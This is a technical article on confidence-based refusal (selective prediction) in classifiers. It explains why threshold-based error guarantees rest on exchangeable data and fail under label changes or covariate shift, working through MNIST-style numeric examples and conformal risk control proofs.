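# Why confidence-based refusal loses its error guarantee when the data distribution changes: the role of exchangeability

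## Refusing on low confidence, and what exchangeable data are

Confidence-based refusal is a way to limit a predictive model's errors by letting the system decline to answer. For every input, the system computes a prediction and a score that ranks how likely the prediction is to be right. The user gets the prediction if the score reaches a threshold and a refusal otherwise. In a hospital, a refusal might mean more tests or referral to a human expert. The method is also called selective prediction or, in *Learn then Test* (2021), classification with a reject option or with abstention.

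Confidence-based refusal is appealing because it offers a guarantee about errors. The user chooses a tolerable error rate and uses labelled examples to set a confidence threshold that keeps the answers within that rate. The guarantee holds when the labelled examples and later inputs are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. If the data distribution changes after the threshold is set, the guarantee no longer holds.

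### A digit classifier that can refuse

MNIST is a standard public collection of 70,000 images of single handwritten digits. Each image is a list of 784 pixel values with a label from 0 to 9. In *SafePredict*, Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues (2017) used MNIST to build a system that reads these digits and can refuse to answer, which will be the running example.

The base predictor is the model whose predictions the system either passes on or withholds. Here it is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The confidence score s(x) is the probability that the forest assigns to the digit it picks for image x, computed without the true label. The threshold θ is the score below which the system refuses. The acceptance rate is the fraction of images that get an answer, and the accepted error rate is the error rate among those answers. The target error rate ε is the rate the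 user will tolerate; Kocak and colleagues chose 8%. Calibration data are the labelled images used to choose θ.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that four candidate thresholds give these results:

| Threshold θ | Answers given | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12.0% |
| 0.4 | 930 | 84 | 93% | 9.0% |
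| 0.5 | 880 | 66 | 88% | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3.0% |

With a target of 8%, the user chooses 0.5, the lowest of the four thresholds that keeps the observed error within the target. A threshold of 0.7 would also meet the target, but it would refuse another 180 images, 135 of which the forest classified correctly. A threshold chosen this way, without allowing for chance variation in the calibration sample, is called a plug-in threshold. A more careful user computes an upper confidence bound on the accepted error rate and chooses a certified threshold, one whose bound is within the target.

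The accepted error rate divides by the answers given and not by all the images. At θ = 0.5 the system gives a wrong answer on 6.6% of all images, but 7.5% of its answers are wrong, and the target applies to the 7.5%. In symbols, with f(x) for the prediction and y for the true label,

accepted error rate = Pr( f(x) ≠ y | s(x) ≥ θ ) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y and s(x) ≥ θ ) / Pr( s(x) ≥ θ ).

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define the accepted error rate by the same ratio. The numerator and denominator both change with θ, so raising the threshold does not always lower the rate. If raising θ slightly above 0.5 withheld ten more answers and all ten were correct, the rate would rise from 66/880 to 66/870. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, has to work around this when he proves an error guarantee for refusal with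 exchangeable data.

The score need not be an accurate probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that it rank the inputs well, and for neural networks they use the largest output of the final layer, which some researchers do not consider a probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a threshold certified for a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and was wrong on 4.9%. They had randomly split one pool of images into calibration and test sets, which matters for what follows.

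Calibration images should also be images that the forest has not trained on. A forest makes fewer errors and gives higher scores on its training images than on new ones, so a threshold chosen on the training images would be too low even if handwriting never changed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv, like many writers on selective prediction, call the acceptance rate "coverage". The word means something else in conformal prediction, a related family of methods. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels, and its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true one. Vovk (2025), in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, defines an error as a set that misses the true label. With only two possible labels, a set that holds both amounts to a refusal, and Kocak, Erkip and Shasha (2016) count it as one in *Conjugate Conformal Prediction for Online Binary Classification*.

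The two usages of "coverage" lead to different calculations. A set that holds both labels cannot be wrong, so it lowers the conformal error rate without giving an answer. Suppose a two-label conformal predictor has 95% coverage, and half of its sets hold both labels while the other half hold one. All the errors fall on the single-label sets, so 10% of those are wrong. The system refuses half of its inputs, but a reader who took "95% coverage" to mean the share of inputs answered would think it refuses only 5%.

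### Setting the threshold once, or updating it

In the batch setting, someone sets the threshold once, using a fixed collection of labelled examples, and the system then keeps that threshold. In the online setting, inputs arrive one at a time. The system predicts or refuses on image t, then receives the true label, which it can use before image t + 1 arrives.

Kocak and colleagues worked online, retraining the forest and choosing the threshold again after every 100 images. To choose the threshold, they used cross-validation over all the images so far. They held out part of the data, trained on the rest, recorded scores and mistakes on the held-out part, and repeated this with other parts. They then took the smallest threshold whose error on the held-out answers was below 8%.

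In the online setting the system keeps learning, but this is at best a partial remedy for changing data. The threshold always comes from past images, and after a change most of those are out of date. The system also needs to receive the correct labels, including those for the images it answered. In many real systems, a human labels the refused images but nobody checks the answered ones.

### Exchangeable data

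Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the examples in order of arrival, where each Z is an image together with its label. They are exchangeable, in the definition of *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ).

For refusal, the list has to include both the calibration images and the next image. Exchangeability then means that the new image could just as well have swapped places with any calibration image. It is a property of the process that produces the data, and nobody can confirm it with certainty from a single list of images.

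Independent draws from one distribution are the simplest case of exchangeable data. Their joint probability is a product with one factor per example, and reordering the factors does not change the product.

Exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing three red balls and seven black ones. The draws are dependent, because the chance of red is 3/10 on the first draw but 2/9 on the second if the first ball was red. Yet red then black has probability 3/10 × 7/9 = 21/90, and black then red has the same probability, 7/10 × 3/9 = 21/90. Longer sequences of the same length are also equally likely if they contain the same number of red balls, so the draws are exchangeable.

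The digit experiment starts with an urn of this kind. Kocak and colleagues shuffled MNIST and took the first 10,000 images, which is the same as drawing 10,000 from an urn of 70,000 without replacement. Shuffling makes any fixed list exchangeable, however it was collected. So if a post office collects a year of digits, shuffles them and splits them into calibration and test halves, the threshold will look fine on the test half even if the handwriting changed completely in June. The test measures performance on more images from the same shuffled pile, not on next month's mail.

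Now suppose the data have a change point, with the first 5,000 examples drawn from a distribution P and all later ones from a different distribution Q. This sequence is not exchangeable. Exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out, because a permutation can move any of them to first place. In the digit experiment, the team picked a random permutation of the ten labels and applied it to the label of every image after the 5,000th. If it changed the label 3 to 7, images shaped like a 3 but labeled 7 would occur very rarely among the early examples and make up about a tenth of the later ones. Swapping the first example with the last would therefore change the joint distribution.

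Exchangeable data points must all have the same distribution, but that alone does not make them exchangeable. If mail arrives in bundles from the same sender, each image taken alone may have the same distribution as any other, but neighbouring images resemble each other more than images far apart do. Shuffling the images would destroy this pattern, so they are not exchangeable. Kocak, Erkip and Shasha say that stock returns are exchangeable, while stock prices are not. Their claim about returns is too strong, since days with large price movements tend to come in clusters.

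Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. For example, someone could toss a coin to choose between two post offices and then take every calibration and future image from the chosen office. The sequence is exchangeable because any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, but it is not independent because the first few images are enough to tell which office was chosen. Vovk recalls de Finetti's theorem, which represents every exchangeable distribution of an infinite sequence as a mixture of independent-draw distributions, under a mild technical condition. The two assumptions differ greatly for finite sequences. Vovk cites an event that is certain under some exchangeable distribution of N examples but has probability at most 2^(−N+1) under any independent-draw distribution. Kocak and colleagues describe "exchangeable" as essentially independent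 and identically distributed, which is reasonable for a long stream but imprecise for a short one. For refusal, the two assumptions mostly fail together, since a change point violates both.

Three terms for such failures will recur.

- A change point is the moment at which the data distribution switches from P to Q. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, treat it as the moment when the model needs retraining.
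- Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the relation of label to input stays the same, as when the post office starts to serve a town with different handwriting.
- A labelling change is a change in the relation of label to input while the inputs stay the same; the relabelling of the digits after image 5,000 is a pure case.

Outside the laboratory the last two often come mixed.

### Where the rule and the assumption come from

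Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise printed characters and may reject those they are unsure of. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, took the statistics of the signal and the noise as given, and looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected loss. Kocak states the resulting rule in a talk on *SafePredict*. Let an error have loss 1 and a refusal have loss κ, and let p be the probability of the most likely label given the input. Answering has expected loss 1 − p, so the system should answer exactly when p ≥ 1 − κ. If κ = 0.1, it answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. Every accepted answer then has an error probability of at most κ, so the average error probability over all accepted answers is also at most κ. Chow's rule starts from the true probabilities, so it needs no calibration data and no assumption about the order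 of the data.

The true probabilities are rarely known. *SafePredict* notes that estimating them for complex data can be harder than the classification itself, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The usual solution, as in the digit example, is to use whatever score the model provides and set the threshold using labelled data. This replaces Chow's assumption that the distribution is known with the assumption that the labelled data resemble future data.

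Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, uses the weakest convenient form of that assumption, which is that the data are exchangeable. It also requires the learning procedure to ignore the order of its training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that under these conditions a conformal predictor with random tie-breaking errs with probability exactly ε, independently on each trial. Kocak, Erkip and Shasha based their 2016 method for refusing in two-label problems on conformal prediction, and exchangeability was their only statistical assumption about the data.

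*SafePredict*, which the same three wrote with Ramirez a year later, mainly proposes a refusal method that works without any assumption about the data. The claim about confidence-based refusal comes up in the discussion of the experiments, where the confidence-based system had exceeded its target error rate after the change point. Kocak and colleagues attribute this to the system's need for data points that are "(at least approximately) exchangeable", a condition that fails once the labels change. The claim stayed in their revised text, and the journal version came out in 2021.

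That sentence explains a plot and is not a theorem, and its "needs" is ambiguous. Exchangeability is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary for a low error rate. If the post office's customers all took up neater handwriting, the data would stop being exchangeable, and the accepted error rate would probably fall. At every change point, we lose the reason to expect the system's errors to stay within the target. Whether they exceed it depends on what changed and by how much, and Kocak and colleagues don't quantify "approximately".

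## How a threshold gets its error guarantee from exchangeable data

The weaker version of the guarantee holds on average. If someone repeatedly drew calibration images, chose a threshold and then received a new image, the error rate among the answers would stay within the target. The stronger version applies to the particular threshold the user ends up with: the probability that its accepted error rate exceeds the target is at most δ. The weaker version has the shorter proof, which uses exchangeability in a single line.

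### The error rate as an average loss

Because the accepted error rate is a ratio, it is awkward to average. Angelopoulos removes the ratio by giving every example a loss, including the examples that the system refuses:

loss(θ) = 1{wrong and accepted} − ε · 1{accepted} + ε.

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and a refusal costs ε. Taking expectations and cancelling the ε on both sides gives

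expected loss ≤ ε exactly when Pr(wrong and accepted) ≤ ε · Pr(accepted),

and the right-hand condition is the same as an accepted error rate of at most ε, provided the system answers at all.

In the example with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 8%, the threshold 0.5 gave 66 wrong answers, 814 right ones and 120 refusals. The average loss is (66 + 120 × 0.08)/1,000 = 0.0756, which is within 0.08. At 0.4 it is (84 + 70 × 0.08)/1,000 = 0.0896, which is too high. So the lowest threshold with an average loss of at most ε is just the plug-in threshold under another description. (Angelopoulos has the system accept only scores strictly above θ, which matters only for an image whose score equals the threshold.)

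### Trading places with the new image

Take a forest that someone has already trained on other images. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration images with their labels, and let Zₙ₊₁ be the new image, whose label nobody knows yet. Write θ₋ᵢ for the threshold that the rule would choose from all the images except Zᵢ. The system actually uses θ₋₍ₙ₊₁₎, the threshold chosen without the new image. Its expected loss on that image satisfies

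E[ loss of Zₙ₊₁ at θ₋₍ₙ₊₁₎ ] = E[ average over i = 1, …, n + 1 of the loss of Zᵢ at θ₋ᵢ ].

This equation is the step that uses exchangeability. Swapping Zᵢ with Zₙ₊₁ leaves the joint distribution of the list unchanged, so the held-out image and the other n images have the same joint distribution whichever image we hold out. The rule must also ignore the order of its calibration images, as the plug-in rule does. Every term in the average then has the same expectation as the left-hand side.

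The left-hand side concerns an unlabelled image, while the right-hand side is an average over a complete list, so we can get some information about it by simple counting.

In an invented example with seven images and a target error rate of 25%, the forest's answers from highest score to lowest are right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A user with all seven labels could answer the top five with one error, a rate of 20%. Answering the sixth as well would give two errors in six, which exceeds the target. We then hold out each image in turn, choose the lowest threshold that keeps the observed error on the other six within 25%, and apply it to the held-out image.

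| Rank by score | Forest's answer | Threshold from all seven | Threshold from the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | wrong | accepts | accepts |
| 5 | right | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | wrong | refuses | accepts |
| 7 | wrong | refuses | refuses |

The two columns differ at the sixth image. If its label is in the calibration data, the system's error on that image keeps the threshold from dropping. Without the label, the threshold drops to the seventh image's score, and the system answers the sixth image incorrectly. In the last column, the system answers six images and gets two wrong, an error rate of 33%.

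If the seven images arrive in exchangeable order, each is equally likely to come last and so to be the new one. The last column then describes what the user faces, and the error rate is 33%, even though the rule always kept the observed rate within 25%. Exchangeability determines which average to compute but does not by itself keep that average within 25%.

Angelopoulos closes the gap with a second condition, stability, which compares the thresholds θ₋ᵢ with the threshold that the rule would choose from the complete list. Nobody can compute the complete-list threshold in practice, because it depends on the missing label, but it serves as a reference. The rule is β-stable if holding out each image in turn raises the average loss by at most β in expectation. In the seven-image case, the average loss is 1.5/7 with the complete-list threshold and 2.25/7 with the held-out thresholds θ₋ᵢ, an increase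 of about 0.107.

The proof is then short:

expected loss on the new image
= expected average loss at the held-out thresholds (exchangeability)
≤ expected average loss at the complete-list threshold + β (stability)
≤ ε + β (the way the rule chooses its threshold).

The last step holds for any list of images, because the rule picks a threshold that meets the condition on that list. If no other threshold meets it, refusing everything does, with an average loss of exactly ε. So only the first step connects the images we already have to the next one.

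### Why refusal needs stability

For many other error measures, exchangeability is enough. An older method called conformal risk control works for any loss that never increases as the threshold rises. It adds one fictitious example with the worst possible loss to the calibration average before comparing it with the target. The resulting threshold is at least as high as the complete-list threshold, whatever the missing label turns out to be, so the held-out average loss cannot exceed the complete-list average, and β is zero.

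A post office could use this to keep wrong answers below 8% of *all* images, because raising the threshold only removes wrong answers. It can't use the same proof for the share of wrong answers among the answers *given*, because raising the threshold past a correctly read digit then increases the loss from 0 to ε, so a higher threshold isn't always safer.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) uses a known counterexample to examine how badly the error guarantee can fail. In it, the last threshold produces no errors. Each of the other m thresholds has the same true error probability p, which is above the target, and errors at different thresholds are independent. If each of these m thresholds has probability q of looking acceptable on the calibration data, the rule picks one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m, so the expected error is p(1 − (1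 − q)^m).

With a target of 10%, p = 20% and 20 calibration examples, a bad threshold passes if it makes at most one error, which happens with probability 0.069. The expected error is 1.4% with one bad threshold, 10.2% with ten (already over the target), and almost 20% with a hundred. The data are exchangeable throughout, so the excess error comes from searching through many candidates and choosing one that passed by luck. With 200 calibration examples, the same search through a hundred bad thresholds has an expected error below 1%.

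For independent draws and any loss between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues show that searching over m thresholds with n calibration examples adds at most a term of order √(log m / n) to the expected loss. They also prove that this order cannot be improved in general for this selection rule. With 100 thresholds, the added term is 1.8 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 5.6 points for 1,000, which is large compared with a target of 8%.

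Confidence-based refusal is much better behaved than the counterexample, though. Neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same images, so their errors are far from independent, and each image's loss changes only once, when the threshold passes its score. Angelopoulos uses this to bound β. Sort the images by score, and let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when someone removes a single image. An image's loss can change only if its score lies between the old threshold and the new one. At most 2K images are in that position, and each changes by at most the larger of ε and 1 − ε, so

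β ≤ 2 · max(ε, 1 − ε) · E[K] / (n + 1).

With 1,000 calibration images, a target of 8% and an expected K of 5, this gives β ≤ 0.0092. The bound is useful when the score ranks the images well, because the error rate then crosses the target sharply at one score. If the error rate stays near the target over a wide range of scores, removing one image can move the threshold far.

Angelopoulos estimates β from the calibration data with the bootstrap. He draws new lists from the calibration examples with replacement and measures on each how much the average loss rises when he holds examples out. He tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a standard neural network, 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90% among the answers. The estimate was 0.006, about a ninth of the general bound for 100 thresholds. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and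 slightly above 90% with it. He leaves open whether the bootstrap estimate itself can be given a guarantee, so the corrected method falls slightly short of having a full finite-sample proof.

### Dividing by the acceptance rate

The proof so far bounds the expected loss by ε + β. The user wants a bound on the error rate among the answers, and the last step needs some care. Writing out the loss and cancelling ε leaves

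Pr(wrong and accepted) ≤ ε · Pr(accepted) + β.

Dividing by the probability of acceptance gives

accepted error rate ≤ ε + β / Pr(accepted).

The slack grows as the system answers less often, because the excess loss is divided by the fraction of images answered. In the seven-image case, the expected loss was 2.25/7, or about 0.321, which is 0.071 above the target of 0.25. The system answered six of the seven images, so the slack in the error rate is 0.071 divided by 6/7, or 0.083. Adding this to the target gives the error rate of 33%.

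In the version of 24 February 2026, Corollary 3 of Angelopoulos's paper omits this divisor and gives the bound as ε + β. The difference is small for a system that answers most inputs. With a target of 8% and β = 0.0092, the correct bound at an acceptance rate of 88% is 9.0%, while the corollary gives 8.9%. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the correct bound is 17.2%, but the corollary still gives 8.9%. Low acceptance rates are common when the base predictor is weak or the target is strict, which is also when users most want a guarantee.

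One can also avoid the division by correcting earlier. If the rule requires an average calibration loss of at most ε − β, the expected loss on the new image is at most ε, and there is no slack left to divide. In the digit example, the limit drops from 0.08 to 0.0708. The threshold 0.5 has an average loss of 0.0756 and no longer passes, so the user moves up to 0.7. The guarantee assumes that the stricter rule is as stable as the original one and that some threshold meets the stricter limit. Refusing everything does not meet it, because the average loss is then ε.

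The acceptance rate appears in other proofs for the same reason. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify the accepted error rate together with a minimum acceptance rate π. A bound that uses only the range of the loss has an allowance for chance that grows like 1/π. Their bound also uses the observed variance, which reduces this growth to 1/√π. This helps because a system that seldom answers also seldom gives a wrong answer, so its count of wrong answers varies little. For a system that answers 4% of its inputs, the two factors are 25 and 5.

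### A guarantee for the threshold in hand

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for a particular calibration set. A post office calibrates once, and if its 1,000 images happen to be unusually easy, its threshold will be too low for as long as it keeps the system. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this in 2017 with the Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR) algorithm, which certified the thresholds in the CIFAR-10 results quoted earlier.

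SGR starts from the binomial distribution. Suppose a threshold accepts k calibration examples and e of the answers are wrong. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, e behaves like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the true accepted error rate. Let b be the error rate at which e or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ′:

Σ (j = 0 to e) C(k, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(k − j) = δ′,

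where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of k. The true rate exceeds b with probability at most δ′. No division by the acceptance rate is necessary here, because the calculation uses only accepted examples. A low acceptance rate makes itself felt through a smaller k, which pushes b up.

The algorithm then searches for a low threshold whose bound b is still within the target. It sorts the m calibration examples by score and tries the middle score as the threshold. If the bound is within the target, it tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps. The bound at each step could fail by chance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ equally among the steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so all the bounds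 hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used about 5,000 calibration images, which means 13 steps, with δ set to 0.001. For a target error of 2%, the algorithm chose a threshold that accepted 84.8% of the calibration images, with an observed error of 1.60% and an upper bound of 1.99%. On the test images, the system answered 84.7% and was wrong on 1.49% of those.

The proof that Geifman and El-Yaniv sketch has a gap. It applies the binomial bound at each step as though the threshold had been fixed in advance, but the search chooses each threshold based on the errors at the previous ones. Dividing δ among all the candidate thresholds, rather than only those the search visits, closes the gap but makes the bound stricter. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) does this by using δ/n for each of n candidates.

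The binomial bound also assumes independent draws, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Exchangeability of a finite sample is not enough for the bound, but by de Finetti's theorem the bound still holds for an infinite exchangeable sequence. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two post offices supplies the images, the images are independent draws once the office is known, so the bound holds for either office and therefore overall.

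When the pool of images is finite, the certificate can fail more often than δ allows. Suppose an urn contains 101 images, and the forest answers all of them but gets three wrong. The user draws 100 images for calibration and leaves one, so the calibration set contains two or three errors. Under the binomial formula, three or fewer errors in 100 would have a probability of only 0.8% if the true rate were 10%, so the user certifies an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 1%. But with probability 3/101, the remaining image is one the forest gets wrong, which makes the error rate on the remaining data 100%. The certificate therefore fails about 3% of the time, three times the allowed rate. The average guarantee still holds, because over all draws the last image gets a wrong answer with probability 3/101, well within 10%. The distinction matters little in practice for a long stream of mail, because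 the supply of images is not about to run out.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) proves a high-probability guarantee for two-class problems that limits the error rate separately within each true class. Because the limits are per class, they still hold if the proportions of the two classes change between calibration and use, as long as the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. A limit on the overall accepted error rate can fail under the same change, because that rate rises when the harder class becomes more common.

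### What certification costs

In the digit example, the plug-in threshold of 0.5 gave 66 errors in 880 answers, or 7.5%. If the true accepted error rate were exactly 8%, about three in ten samples would have an error rate this low. A user who wants δ = 10% and divides it equally among the four candidate thresholds can allow a chance of only 2.5% for each, so 0.5 does not pass. The threshold 0.7 gave 21 errors in 700 answers. If the true rate were 8%, a result this low would occur less than once in a million samples, so 0.7 passes. The certified threshold is therefore 0.7, which lowers the acceptance rate from 88% to 70%. A finer set of candidates could recover some of that loss.

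The plug-in rule's search also favours thresholds where the calibration sample happens to show too few errors. Zhou and Wang found that the rule's error rate exceeded a 5% target in 49% to 73% of their simulated trials with exchangeable data. This is consistent with Angelopoulos's average guarantee for the same rule, because the error rate can be above the target in half of all trials and below it in the other half, with an average close to the target. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user can spread the risk over many separately calibrated systems or has only one.

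It helps to ask how much data a certificate takes in the most favourable case, when the accepted calibration examples contain no errors at all. The binomial sum then has a single term, and the certificate requires

(1 − ε)^k ≤ δ′.

A system whose true error rate is ε must be very unlikely to give k right answers in a row. Zhou and Wang use 200 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, so δ′ = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. For ε = 0.1 this gives k = 73, since 0.9^73 is about 0.00046 while 0.9^72 is slightly above 0.0005. For ε = 0.05 it gives k = 149. Under the plug-in rule, a single accepted example would be enough if the forest classified it correctly.

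The choice of bound also affects whether a threshold can be certified. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and more general, but in the error-free case it requires k ≥ ln(1/δ′)/(2ε²), which is about 380 for ε = 0.1 and 1,520 for ε = 0.05. With 200 calibration examples, it could not certify either target even for a perfect predictor. A system may therefore refuse everything after calibration because its bound is loose, even if the predictor is accurate.

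Real predictors make some errors, so the number of accepted examples needed depends on how far the true error rate lies below the target. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of obtaining a certificate. For a target of 10%, a true accepted error rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, a user needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of getting the certificate. If the user wants separate certificates for fifty groups of inputs at once, each group needs 450. If the true error rate in those groups is 9%, each needs 13,407. Adding certificates raises the requirement fairly slowly, but narrowing the margin between the true error rate and the target raises it sharply.

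A user who wants to answer as many inputs as possible wants a threshold whose true error rate is close to the target, and these thresholds are the hardest to certify. Plug-in thresholds therefore remain popular even though they have no certificate.

### When filtering by score disturbs exchangeability

If all the images are exchangeable, the accepted images (those with high scores) are also exchangeable when the user fixes the threshold beforehand or sets it on separate data. They may not be if the threshold comes from the same calibration images.

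Suppose, as an extreme case, that the rule sets the threshold at the highest score among the calibration images and that no two scores are equal. The system then accepts one calibration image, and the new image must score higher than that one to be accepted. Whenever the system accepts both, the new image has the higher score, and the rule makes the reverse order impossible. The accepted images are therefore not exchangeable, although the full list is.

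An ordinary threshold produces a milder version of the same effect. If the threshold equals the score of some calibration image, one accepted calibration image always scores exactly at the threshold, while the new image can score anywhere above it.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, state a condition that prevents this. They call a selection rule symmetric if it treats all n + 1 images alike, so that reordering the list only reorders the selection. They prove that under a symmetric rule, the selected images are exchangeable given which positions the rule selected. The proof takes any permutation of the selected images and leaves the refused ones in place. This permutation does not change the joint distribution, because the full list is exchangeable, and it does not change which positions the rule selects, because the rule is symmetric.

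Their method answers with sets of labels and uses a score threshold to fix the share of inputs that get an answer. To make the rule symmetric, they compute the threshold from the scores of the calibration images and the new image together, which is possible because a score does not depend on the true label. The system must therefore recompute the threshold for every new image. They also give a version that sets the threshold once, from the calibration images alone. For this version, they assume independent draws instead of claiming that the accepted images are exchangeable. They bound the acceptance rate and the loss on accepted inputs separately, then divide one bound by the other. In tests on CIFAR-10 and retinal photographs, both versions kept the loss within its target and performed almost identically.

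The symmetric construction does not work for a threshold that must limit the error rate among accepted answers. Such a threshold depends on which calibration answers were wrong, so treating the new image the same way would require its label. Angelopoulos's proof avoids this problem by assigning refusals a loss of ε. Every image then has a loss, whether or not the system answers it, so the proof can use the exchangeability of the full list of images before any filtering. It does not need to assume that the accepted images are exchangeable among themselves.

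## How a change in the distribution raises the error rate among accepted predictions

If the calibration images come from P and the new image comes from Q, they are no longer exchangeable, and the calibration average estimates the expected loss under P, not under Q. To isolate the effect of this change, we keep the forest and the threshold fixed and change only the distribution of the images. We also assume that the calibration sample was so large that its error rates are the true ones under P. Any excess error then comes from the change in distribution rather than from chance variation in the calibration sample.

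### Averaging the error over the accepted scores

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the accuracy of the accepted answers as an average. For each accepted input they take the probability that the prediction is right, and they average these probabilities over all accepted inputs. Grouping the inputs by score gives the accepted error rate in a convenient form:

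accepted error rate under Q = Σ (over s ≥ θ) q(s) · e_Q(s).

Here q(s) is the share of accepted inputs that have score s, and e_Q(s) is the error probability at that score. (For a continuous score, the sum becomes an integral.) With p(s) and e_P(s) for the same quantities under P, the change in the error rate is

rate under Q − rate under P = Σ q(s) · [e_Q(s) − e_P(s)] + Σ [q(s) − p(s)] · e_P(s).

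The first sum is the effect of a change in how often predictions with a given score are wrong, and the second is the effect of a change in the mix of scores. Either change can raise the error rate above the target with the threshold unchanged.

In the digit example, a small change in the mix of scores is enough to push the error rate above the 8% target. Of the 880 images that scored at least 0.5 and were accepted, 700 scored at least 0.7, and the forest got 3% of those wrong. The other 180 scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and it got 25% of those wrong. The overall error rate of 7.5% is the average of these two rates, weighted by each band's share of the accepted images. If the lower band's share grows from 20.5% to 23% and the error rate within each band stays the same, the overall rate passes 8%. If the share grows to 40%, the overall rate is 11.8%.

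The margin is thin because the plug-in rule accepts less and less reliable answers until their errors nearly offset the extra accuracy at high scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts answers in a score range where one in four is wrong, and the average error rate stays acceptable only if high-scoring images are common enough.

### When the labels change

A change in labelling affects the error rate among accepted predictions only by changing how often predictions are wrong at each confidence score. In Angelopoulos's formulation, deterministic models compute both the prediction and the confidence from the input, so the true label affects neither. If only the images' labels change, the forest gives the same answers with the same scores, and the system accepts the same share of images.

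Suppose that every digit gets a new label, with 0 becoming 1, 1 becoming 2, and so on up to 9, which becomes 0. At the threshold 0.5, the forest used to give 814 right answers and 66 wrong ones. All 814 are now wrong. A few of the 66 become right by coincidence, as when the forest had misread a 3 as a 4. The accepted error rate is therefore at least 814/880, or 92.5%. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

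| Threshold θ | Acceptance rate before and after | Error rate before | Lowest possible error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

Refusing more images now raises the minimum error rate among accepted predictions, because only answers that were wrong before the change can be right after it. Those answers are concentrated at low scores, where a higher threshold removes them. With two classes and swapped labels, an answer that had a 99% chance of being right before the change now has a 1% chance.

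The random permutation that Kocak and colleagues used can leave some digits unchanged, and on average it leaves one. For any given image, the new label is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, so it matches the forest's answer with probability 1/10, whether that answer was right or wrong before the permutation. Averaged over all possible permutations, the error rate among accepted predictions is therefore 90% at every threshold. The rate for a particular permutation can be higher or lower. About 37% of permutations leave no digit unchanged, another 37% leave exactly one, and the rest leave two or more. The forest keeps predicting the old digits until retraining on enough relabelled images changes its answers.

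Most real labelling changes affect only some of the inputs. Suppose a hospital lowers the systolic pressure at which it diagnoses high blood pressure from 140 to 130, and a model learned the old rule from imprecise home measurements. The model is still least confident near 140, so the system refuses to make predictions for patients there. The predictions that become wrong are for patients between 130 and 140. Within that group, the model is most confident about patients close to 130, because they are farthest from the old limit, so the system is most likely to accept its wrong predictions for them.

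### When the inputs change

Under covariate shift, each input keeps its error probability. Suppose that 80% of the accepted images are easy, with an error probability of 1%, and 20% are hard, with an error probability of 21%. The accepted error rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%,

which just meets a target of 5%. If half of the accepted images are easy and half are hard, it becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%.

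The forest's error rate on each kind of image has not changed. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) treats the target error rate as a budget. Inputs with an error probability below the target add to the budget, and inputs with one above it draw from it. Here each easy answer adds 4 percentage points and each hard answer draws 16, so four easy answers offset one hard one. Before the shift there were exactly four easy answers for every hard one, but afterwards there is only one, so the error rate among accepted predictions rises above the target.

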